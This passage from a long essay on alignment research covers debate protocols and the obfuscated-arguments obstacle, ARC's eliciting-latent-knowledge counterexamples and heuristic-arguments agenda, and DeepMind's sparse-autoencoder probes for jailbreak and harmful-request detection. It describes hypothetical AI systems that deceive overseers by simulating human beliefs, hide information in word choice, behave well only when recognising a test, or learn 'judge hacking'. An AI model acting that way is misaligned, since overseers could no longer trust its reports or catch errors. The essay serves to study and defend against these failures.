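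The honest debater also can't always explain why an argument looks suspicious. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that a certain way of setting up a new one will get messy. That feeling can be reliable, but it comes from experience, and the physicist can't derive it step by step for a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and wrote that the problem might be "an important quantitative limitation" for debate. They thought the same of iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's related scheme for building up an AI system's answers from many small questions that a person could answer. The problem limits the size of the arguments that debate can verify. With realistic debaters, the range of questions shrinks from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the problems whose answers come with a proof short enough to write out and check. Debate could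 still help with arguments too long for a person to check unaided, but Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions depend on arguments too large for debate to verify.

Years before the trials, Irving and others had pointed out that an honest debater could in theory face an impossible amount of computation, and they had continued working on debate. The trials showed that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations, and that judges would struggle to tell them from honest play.

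The evidence for that was thin, as Barnes acknowledged. She and her colleagues believed the problem could arise for every physics question they had studied. But when a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could spot the flaws, she answered "Not systematically". In April 2021 she said on the AXRP podcast that the team had mostly judged the arguments by eye and hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" the problem. She was pessimistic, but did not think other people should necessarily believe her.

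This argument that debate could fail had a clear mechanism, support from an informal experiment and a modest conclusion. Anyone could follow the mechanism, but only someone who knew physics could check the examples.

### Who stopped and who carried on

By the time of that interview, Barnes was still at OpenAI but had stopped working on debate. She said she and her colleagues had fixed several problems by changing the rules, but this one needed "a completely different approach". Debate now looked to her "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

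She had in mind Christiano's imitative generalisation, which deals with knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Suppose every husky in a set of training photographs is standing on snow. A system may learn that snow means husky, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. In imitative generalisation, the developers search for written instructions that people find plausible in advance and that let them label the known photographs correctly. People would doubt an instruction to look for snow. People then use the best instructions to label new photographs, and the system learns from their labels.

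Barnes told AXRP that the researchers had no version of imitative generalisation "that actually seems like it would work". She therefore moved on without the better rival that Lakatos expected scientists to wait for. But imitative generalisation would itself use debate to help people examine instructions too long to read, so she was moving her effort to a missing part of a larger plan, a smaller step than giving the plan up.

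Christiano was leaving OpenAI at about the same time to start a research organisation. When he appeared on AXRP in December 2021, he was at the Alignment Research Center, where he later developed a research method built on counterexamples. His departure could instead explain why the debate trials ended, since he and Barnes were the project's two main researchers.

The finding probably mattered more to the change of direction than the departures from OpenAI did. In their 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano had already named learning from patterns as the next thing to investigate. Barnes stopped working on debate while she was still employed at OpenAI, and she gave a technical reason only a few months after the report came out. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have kept a debate project going if Christiano had stayed. Neither of their accounts suggests that he left because of the finding.

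Other people read the same report and worked on debate anyway. In slides for an alignment workshop, Bowman (2023) presented debate between AI systems, with a human moderator, as the primary agenda of his work with Tamera Lanham of Anthropic on scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check. The slides cite the 2020 report, and in the accompanying talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman acknowledged a big debt to earlier research, including Barnes's.

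Researchers could reasonably take up debate after reading the report. Barnes and Christiano had said that debate might handle fewer questions than people had hoped, and a limited method may still be the best one available. The report was a strong reason to look elsewhere for researchers who needed debate to reveal everything an AI system knows, but a much weaker one for those who wanted to make human judges somewhat more accurate.

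Experiments with language models in 2023 and 2024 gave some signs that debate helps judges reach more accurate answers on standard sets of questions, but they don't show that the obstacle is harmless. Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), thought the follow-up experiments had been too underpowered to detect it.

In an undated comment, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a different reason for debate's slow progress. He agreed that debate "doesn't work yet" and suggested that the main bottleneck, possibly the only one, was the models' ability. If he is right, the 2020 obstacle explains little of the slow progress, because the models were not yet good enough at debating to run into it.

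### Writing out the whole argument

Irving treated the obstacle as a problem in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation a task requires. In 2024, he published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains the protocol with the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to combine the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system has to find the studies, discard those with clear flaws and calculate an overall result, and many of these steps require judgements that a person could make.

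In the protocol, the first debater writes out every step, including its prediction of what a person would decide about each study. The second points to one step it considers wrong, and the human judge checks only that step. An honest second debater can win by redoing the work and finding the discrepancy. This takes only slightly more computation than solving the problem, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

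The protocol avoids the 2020 obstacle because the entire argument is written out in steps small enough for a person to judge. But this limits the protocol to arguments short enough to write out. A system may answer a question quickly with a shortcut it learned from its training data, even when a justification in human terms would be as long as the training data.

Barnes had anticipated both the solution and its limitation. When a reader of the 2020 report suggested that debaters write out their arguments in full beforehand, she replied that this would work and was close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice, but that it wouldn't extend debate beyond the smaller class, MA. The 2024 theorem gave this fallback a rigorous basis but did not achieve the original goal.

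The same post also modeled the obstacle mathematically. In one example, a system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, so a full explanation would have a million steps. If the critic knows which large step is wrong, the debaters can write out the 1,000 large steps and expand only that one, for 2,000 steps in total. Otherwise, they have to write out all million. One remedy, which works only in some cases, was to let the critic challenge its opponent to solve related problems, to show that the opponent can solve problems of that kind.

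### Letting the critic be unsure

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (June 2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving announced a protocol, developed with Piliouras, in which the critic no longer has to find the error. One system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges what remains.

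Take a simplified single round with ten subclaims. One is false, so the whole argument fails, but neither system can tell which one it is. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover earns the difference between the estimate and the truth when it names the right direction, and loses the difference when it names the wrong one:

- If it says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.
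- If it says "too high", it loses 0.1 nine times out of ten and gains 0.9 once: 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

The prover gains nothing on average from an error that it can't locate. The estimator can also call the whole argument false without contradicting itself, because its estimates include how the subclaims depend on each other, and here they imply that exactly one subclaim is wrong.

This protection puts honest provers at a disadvantage. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but a dishonest estimator makes the same estimates. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so the prover can gain very little by challenging any of them. To rule out such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

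They measure this with a number, ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. For the ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can add up to certainty that one is false. In another of their examples, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. With the same proportions, ρ is 4 for 30 studies or 3,000, whereas a proof with 3,000 essential steps all at one level would have a ρ of 3,000.

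The difference also affects how much training is required. The number of debates developers need before they can learn anything useful from the results grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that a truthful prover with a stable argument, if it can correctly answer every subclaim in it, can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator. The second is that for any prover that often lies, there is an estimator that needs comparable computation and keeps the prover's average reward below that minimum. The second guarantee holds even if the argument is unstable, so the worst outcome in that case is that the judge rejects a true answer.

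Both guarantees are averages over many questions, so the judge may still get some individual debates wrong. They also depend on the person's final judgements being reliable. One reader asked what would happen if people were systematically biased, for example towards optimistic claims, and Irving called this "a big issue" that needed more work. He added that the two systems must have similar abilities, since a much stronger prover could hide errors that the estimator can't suspect.

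The word "comparable" also allows for an estimator that is much larger. The proof's upper limit on the estimator's size grows by a factor of about 65,000 when the number of subclaims per round goes from five to ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator that is nearly as good.

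### Whether the theorem answers the 2020 finding

Barnes praised the technical work, but wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement that the work shouldn't be "a substantial update" about whether the obstacle was a problem for methods that break arguments into parts. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading because it implies that the method avoids obfuscation. Irving replied, "I agree with this!" and then discussed the experiments he wanted to see.

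Jacob Pfau, who has written about debate with Irving, disagreed with her. He thought most people who knew about the obstacle ought to change their minds significantly, because the theorem showed that the obstacle need not let a dishonest system win and could only stop an honest one from proving its case. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide an error. The difficulty she and Christiano had described was doing this without rejecting sound arguments, and she didn't think the new protocol could handle their original examples.

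Barnes's argument about the 2020 finding is stronger than Pfau's. But Pfau's point matters to anyone deciding whether to use debate, because a method that sometimes rejects true answers is much safer than one that sometimes rewards false ones. How useful such a method is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and nobody knows that. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her trials had argued badly and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. If so, the trials made the obstacle look more common than it is.

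The proof of the theorem then turned out to be wrong. The 2025 version had defined stability in terms of how likely each subclaim was given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired it by looking at each subclaim's probability separately. They joined the original three as co-authors of the corrected paper, which has the same title and is dated 23 July 2026. In it, the six thank Barnes for her probing questions about stability.

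Outsiders could find the mistake because the claim was precise, partly because of the 2020 report. Barnes and Christiano had described two situations that look alike to a judge and explained why an honest debater can't separate them. A mathematician could turn that into the goal of a protocol in which an honest debater can win without doing much more computation than a dishonest one. Barnes could also check the new protocol against the original examples and say where it fell short. Minsky and Papert's doubt about multilayer networks gave researchers no comparable goal.

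The report probably influenced what Irving worked on more than whether he worked on debate. He had helped invent the method, had known about the theoretical difficulty before 2020 and later had the resources of a government institute. In 2025 AISI offered academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000 for alignment research, and Irving advertised them below the announcement of the protocol. By July 2026 he had moved to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

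Experiments on debate lag behind the theory. Barnes and Irving both wanted trials with well-informed human judges and a standard that requires debate to produce the right answer almost every time. Barnes thinks many studies test only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires so many examples that each one has to be cheap and shallow. A July 2026 post that cites Barnes and Christiano gives an update on training models to win debates. According to its title, the training made the models' proposals more accurate but also produced "judge hacking", which usually means learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

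## The Alignment Research Center: a research method built on counterexamples

Barnes and Christiano found the obstacle to debate by watching people argue about physics. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and his new colleagues routinely looked for such obstacles. They worked mostly on paper, and one plausible obstacle was enough for them to reject a proposal.

In 2021 Paul Christiano described how he worked. He would propose an algorithm for training an AI system, then look for a plausible story in which the algorithm produced a system that deceived people and resisted correction, or cost too much to compete with ordinary training. If he found no such story, he specified the algorithm in more detail, which usually made a failure easier to find. If he found one, he added detail to the story to check whether it contradicted itself or anything known about the world. If the story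 was still plausible, he revised the algorithm or looked for a new one.

A story about how a proposal would fail can itself turn out to be wrong. As a counterexample to imitative generalisation, the proposal Barnes turned to after debate, Christiano imagined an AI system that predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom. He then saw that this was impossible, because the computer is part of the world it would have to simulate. But a milder version, in which the system uses concepts unfamiliar to people, had no such contradiction, so he went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

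### Why an unlikely failure is enough

A critic who uses this method only has to show that an algorithm may not work, which is the weakest kind of failure argument. Normally that would be a poor reason to change course, because a resourceful critic can probably find a plausible failure story for most approaches, including good ones.

Christiano wanted an algorithm that would work however AI turned out, so one plausible story of how an algorithm could fail showed that he hadn't found it, even if that algorithm would probably do well in practice. Changing course was also easy, since nobody had built anything yet. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no known failure story at 25–50%. He would also have counted it as a success to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible.

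### Getting a model to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. People judge the forecasts, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to them.

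Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. But if the predictor correctly forecasts a doctored picture, it must somehow have taken the tampering into account. The problem is to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using what the predictor has already computed. The report calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

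The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people can label each case with confidence. The builder hopes that a reporter that learns to answer honestly in these cases will still do so when cases become too hard for people to judge.

The breaker replies that two different reporters would do equally well in this training. An honest reporter translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. The two agree on every easy case, because people get those right. When a stronger AI fakes the picture, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people labelling the cases make a mistake, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

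To make this precise, Christiano and his co-authors assumed that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, a network of facts joined by probabilities. They granted that real systems are much messier, but held that if a predictor did work this way, however unlikely that was, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail".

The builder then proposes that a trusted person, the operator, run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the cases afterwards. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator labels the case correctly, so a reporter that imitates the observer is now penalized.

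This defeats the original human simulator, but the breaker can describe a better one that reasons like an exceptionally thorough person. It checks for all 100 flaws, so it catches every attack a human operator can devise. It would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows, and the training cases can't include such an attack because a human has to invent them.

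Christiano and colleagues next considered proposals in which AI assistants expand what humans understand. They concluded that debate, amplification and imitative generalisation would not solve the problem even if researchers overcame every other difficulty with them, including the one that emerged in the debate trials.

A layperson can follow these counterexamples without running any experiments. Their plausibility is harder to check because it depends on judgements about systems nobody has built. The report limits disagreement by requiring the breaker to argue that the model understands the question and knows the right answer, but gives a plainly wrong one.

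### Paying people to get past the counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it said it wanted a strategy with no known counterexamples, including ones that might never arise in practice. It received 197 proposals. According to *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

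A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it dealt with all the counterexamples published so far. The judges then looked for a new counterexample. Several contestants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the picture is the same, while an honest reporter's answer depends on what really happened. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The judges replied that a dishonest reporter could vary its answers by picking at random among the situations a person would consider possible. The centre had already published that counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

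A more successful idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, and proposals vulnerable to this also earned only honourable mentions. Other contestants limited the possible answers and required them to be consistent with each other. To defeat those proposals, the judges had to assume that the reporter could pass information through its answers about matters that nothing else constrains, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, so they awarded those proposals prizes.

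The judges' rule made it possible to measure progress. Each counterexample either works or doesn't, but one that needs several unusual assumptions is less worrying than one that needs none, and the prizes went to people who forced the judges to assume more in their counterexamples. The judges admitted that they had made many fuzzy judgement calls and had shifted their standards slightly between the two halves of the contest.

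The centre published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions. These counterexamples ruled out the proposals without anyone having to train a model. Most of the proposals explored approaches that the centre had already considered.

### From asking questions to explaining behaviour

By the end of 2022 the centre was working on a different route to the same goal, and had published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, a problem it called central to its approach to ELK. The paper is about heuristic arguments, which give a reason to expect something without proving it. For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime. If whether n is prime had no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, about one number in 190 near a million would start a pair of primes two apart. Similar estimates for larger numbers suggest that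 there are infinitely many such pairs, which mathematicians believe but haven't proved.

The centre hoped to produce arguments of this kind automatically for neural networks. In training, the vault's camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a program had an explanation of that pattern, it might detect when a new plan makes the diamond appear on camera for some other reason, even if no human could understand the explanation. This is called mechanistic anomaly detection. A related aim was to estimate the probability that a model would do something catastrophic but too rare to turn up in tests.

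The contest probably encouraged this change of course. Its counterexamples repeatedly included dishonest reporters that behaved as well in training as honest ones, so it made sense to examine how a system arrives at its answers. The same people were still working on the same problem, and the move can be explained without a loss of funding or a new director.

The effect of one counterexample is easier to trace. Some contestants had proposed recognising a human simulator by its internal resemblance to a model of human behaviour. The judges replied that a simulator might be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could recognise it, which many cryptographers think is possible for any program. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, online by May 2026, one of the centre's researchers writes that it plans to watch a network throughout its training because this kind of scrambling could, in the worst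 case, make it hopeless to analyse only the finished weights.

### Matolcsi's critique

David Matolcsi worked at the centre from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer thought the agenda could succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), he put its chance of working at about 0% and wrote that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. The centre supported his writing about the obstacles, though much of it was negative.

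The agenda relied on what the centre called the no-coincidence principle. The principle is that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. Matolcsi doubted this. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which is that certain grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but the centre's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

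He was more worried about facts that a model picks up from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains this further. But if a program can treat that as a brute fact, it might do the same with the fact that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, and miss a model that is only pretending.

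A program can also put too much computation into finding explanations and run out before it reaches anything to do with deception. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. The program might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. Matolcsi saw no plan for directing the program to the right questions.

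These are failure arguments, but most of his concerns were that the project was extremely ambitious and nobody knew how to build its parts. He compared it to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York. His judgement carries weight because he had seen the work from inside for more than a year. But he also said that he had never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking, and that if he gave the agenda any higher probability, he would be obliged to work on it because of the stakes. His figure of 0% therefore partly reflects a decision to stop and shouldn't be treated as a careful estimate.

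*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* describes a change of mind in the other direction. Someone who had openly criticised the agenda wrote it after spending about three months at the centre on a work trial, and called it a "nuanced 'I was wrong' post". Two people who had not devised the original plan had now examined it closely and reached opposite conclusions, so its merits were evidently hard to check even from inside the centre.

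The centre kept pursuing its agenda, even though it drops an individual algorithm after one plausible failure story. Abandoning the whole agenda would have meant giving up years of work, with no better route to a worst-case solution. Researchers who gave the agenda a 10–20% chance of working and thought success would be extremely valuable had good reason to stay.

### What the staff conceded and what they changed

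In a comment on Matolcsi's post, a staff member argued that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would be useful even if the larger plan failed. Matolcsi replied that researchers couldn't build one without dealing with facts learned from data. After discussing this with colleagues, the staff member agreed that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic use in alignment, and thought both problems were worth working on in parallel to some extent.

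The work changed less than this suggests. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, from October 2024, had already listed learned facts and the risk of counterexamples to the no-coincidence principle as problems. According to the Alignment Research Center researcher, by 2026 the centre had still spent very little time thinking concretely about real-world data, although the problem had recently broken down into more manageable technical questions.

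In 2026 someone who had returned to the centre answered Matolcsi's post again. The new plan drops the idea that some regularities inside a purely computational system need no explanation. If a model is 96.2% less likely to win at chess after losing its queen, researchers should be able to predict that figure by analysing the model. They may take only facts about the outside world as given, and the simpler those facts are, the better. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

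The reply also dropped the plan that had led to Matolcsi's worry about gravity. A model with a trillion parameters would instead get one explanation with roughly a trillion parameters, which a program would learn as the model trained. Unimportant details would no longer need space in the explanation, because the program could work them out when someone asked. The person replying admitted that this made the agenda look much more ambitious, but thought that researchers would find out sooner whether it had failed. Matolcsi thanked them and said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

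His critique may have contributed to these changes, since they addressed the points he had raised. But the centre had also been making technical progress, and the Alignment Research Center researcher attributes the new agenda to that progress and the clearer thinking that came with it.

Much of the progress came from the matching sampling principle. People usually estimate how often a model fails by running it on a sample of inputs, which doesn't help if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The centre instead looks for "mechanistic" estimates, which don't rely on untested cases resembling tested ones. Suppose you check 100 numbers below a billion and find that 60 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling would give an estimate of 60% for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate would start at 50% and barely change, because it doesn't treat the sample as evidence about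 the other numbers. The principle is that for any kind of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights.

The centre has such a method for multilayer perceptrons with random weights and has started a public contest to improve it. Trained networks are much harder because training gives them structure, and the researcher wrote that the centre did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind. He would consider it a major warning sign if this continued. The centre had mostly put mechanistic anomaly detection on hold, and he could not begin to explain how it would work.

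Later in 2026 Christiano returned to lead the centre. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He considered it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. If the agenda fails, he expects a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months. That is an unusually clear condition for changing course, though he hasn't said which result would make him stop.

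### Whether the standard throws away good methods

Many machine-learning researchers expect that a system trained to be honest while it is simple will stay honest, because each later adjustment is small. Several contestants in 2022 based proposals on this idea. The judges answered that a predictor might develop a second, unrelated way of modelling the world. The reporter would then need a new translation, and learning to imitate a human could be simpler than learning that translation.

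Nobody knew how often real networks do this. An engineer would want to find out before giving up the method, but the contest's rules required only that it could happen. Similarly, the original counterexample shows only that training might produce a human simulator. Many people have objected that Christiano's research method rejects proposals because of what could happen in imaginary systems much simpler than any real one.

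Christiano and colleagues replied that a messy real system probably reasons partly in the same ways as their simple ones, and that they saw no reason why the mess would make honesty easier. They also feared that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. Experiments on today's systems can't rule that out. But their first argument is weaker, because training may favour honest reporters for reasons the simple cases leave out, and only experiments could show whether it does.

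Christiano's later estimates support both sides. He now thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Otherwise, he thinks they could in principle be good enough, although companies might still apply them badly. By his figures, the worst-case standard probably rejects some methods that would work. He presents the centre's approach as a backup plan and thinks most alignment work should go into understanding how AI systems actually behave. A small organisation can reasonably keep looking for a method with no known counterexample, but every method available to a company about to release a model has one, so the company must choose among them or not release the model.

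## Sparse autoencoders: measured results that led Google DeepMind to move its researchers

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders, tools that split a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret, after spending much of 2024 on them. The team changed course because a much simpler tool performed better when they compared the two on a real model. ARC's search for explanations is also part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but ARC drops an algorithm when someone imagines a plausible failure.

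### Segerie's case against interpretability

Critics had attacked interpretability as a whole well before that. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected most of a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risk from AI. Neel Nanda, who now leads the DeepMind team, had written the list. Segerie argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He expected that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, its researchers would have done so mainly through ordinary prompting.

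Some of Segerie's arguments gave a clear reason why an approach would fail. He rejected the popular hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and look for the dangerous ones, because he thought a feature isn't dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may only mean that the system can recognise a gun, and an ability such as hacking arises from many parts that look harmless separately. He was also sceptical of Anthropic's work on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

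People in the field could easily follow Segerie's arguments, but his evidence was mostly examples and judgement, and he said he had chosen to err on the side of making claims that were too strong. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, replied that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Abram Demski, who was considering interpretability work, read the essay to see whether it would dissuade him, and reported that it mostly hadn't. He thought that if existing work was unimpressive, people could do better work. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepted that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt, then tried to answer each.

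Segerie had singled out DeepMind and OpenAI and asked for a written plan of what they expected to achieve. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, speaking only for himself, replied that interpretability was a bet on creating new alignment tools, and that it was very hard to predict which ones. But he also wanted researchers to try their methods on practical tasks. He said a practical task "keeps you honest" because people who have misunderstood the model will fail at it.

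The DeepMind team then went further into the area Segerie had doubted. In an undated progress update, it gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Segerie later reviewed his own essay and wrote that he had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because sparse autoencoders worked better than he had expected. He still couldn't name a case where a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer networks from their smallest parts, beat older methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. Daniel Tan, who left that branch after six months partly because it didn't suit him, also noticed that longtime critics were retracting their doubts.

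The essay may have had more effect on what beginners studied. Segerie complained that 14 of the 16 final projects at one training programme in 2023 were about interpretability, and he was later pleased that several programmes had broadened their teaching. One was ML4Good, whose bootcamps he had helped to run. He admitted that he had steered too many people there into interpretability. He also changed course, and co-founded a French centre for AI safety.

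Segerie's argument had no obvious effect on DeepMind. When the team later changed direction, it thanked people who had made the same points earlier and influenced its thinking. It named Stephen Casper, whose writing Segerie had drawn on, but not Segerie. It also thanked Shah for having been right well before the rest of the team. Shah already favoured practical tests when he answered Segerie in 2023, so the team didn't need an outside critic to suggest them.

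### Two ways to read a model's activity

A language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each list. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model has to store more concepts than the list has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular pattern across the whole list.

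A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list x into a much longer list z, with perhaps 73,728 entries, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, holds a direction d for each entry and adds up the directions of the few active entries to get a reconstruction of x:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. The second adds up the sizes of the active entries, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, but they hope that each entry, which they call a feature or a latent, will match one concept. For the prompt "How do I pick a lock?", the active features might represent questions, locks and burglary.

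A linear probe is far simpler. Researchers collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and fit one weight to each number in x. The probe's output depends on whether the weighted total exceeds a threshold, as in a response unit of Rosenblatt's perceptron. A probe can also use an autoencoder's features as input, or only a handful of them.

DeepMind's researchers didn't expect the restricted probe to beat an ordinary one on familiar data, because an ordinary probe learns directly from the labels, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without any. But they thought the restricted probe might do better on unfamiliar data. If every harmless prompt in the training set is a question and every harmful one is an order, a probe with thousands of weights can learn to classify prompts by their question marks instead of their intent. If harmful intent were a simple combination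 of concepts such as danger and violence, a probe limited to a few clean features should use those concepts and have less room for accidental clues.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day support ambitious uses, such as telling whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, the autoencoders should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests because they could measure success objectively, other people cared about the task, and they thought autoencoders might have an advantage at it.

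The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, wordings designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Other prompts contained harmful text inside a harmless request, such as counting the words in it. The researchers tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals. A probe that had only learned to recognize harmful text would do badly on these.

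The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training set. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

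To test whether the autoencoders had been trained on too few conversations, the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUC by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it lowered it by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and 0.039 with one trained on chat data. The autoencoders were therefore discarding information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts.

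The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. Early in the project, the researchers found that a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating the two training collections, and realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the comparison didn't test how the linear probe would handle a flaw that the autoencoders had helped to find, though the researchers thought they could probably have found it in other ways. The episode also shows a weakness in the original prediction, because a probe with few features may well choose the question-mark feature if it separates the training data best.

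Smith and colleagues said they had become more confused about whether even a perfect autoencoder should be expected to outperform the alternative. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple concept, in which case no small set of features would capture it. Or these particular autoencoders may have missed the right features, which better training could fix. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

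### Early gains that disappeared

A single task might have been a bad choice, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one statement follows from another. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, and the main experiments again used Gemma 2 9B, so the two results aren't fully independent. But the lead researchers were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they repeated their core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and released their code so outsiders could check the result.

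Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder probes would help someone who has to build a working classifier. For each of 113 datasets, they trained classifiers using five ordinary methods, picked the one that did best on validation examples, and measured it on separate test examples. They then repeated this with autoencoder probes among the options. When data was plentiful, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the datasets, and average test performance fell slightly.

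They had expected this result, because a few meaningful features should help when an ordinary probe is hard to train. So they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two classes as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half of the training examples. For eight tasks they changed the test data, for instance by translating the prompts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On average, the autoencoders gave no benefit in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than a standard linear probe on the changed test data.

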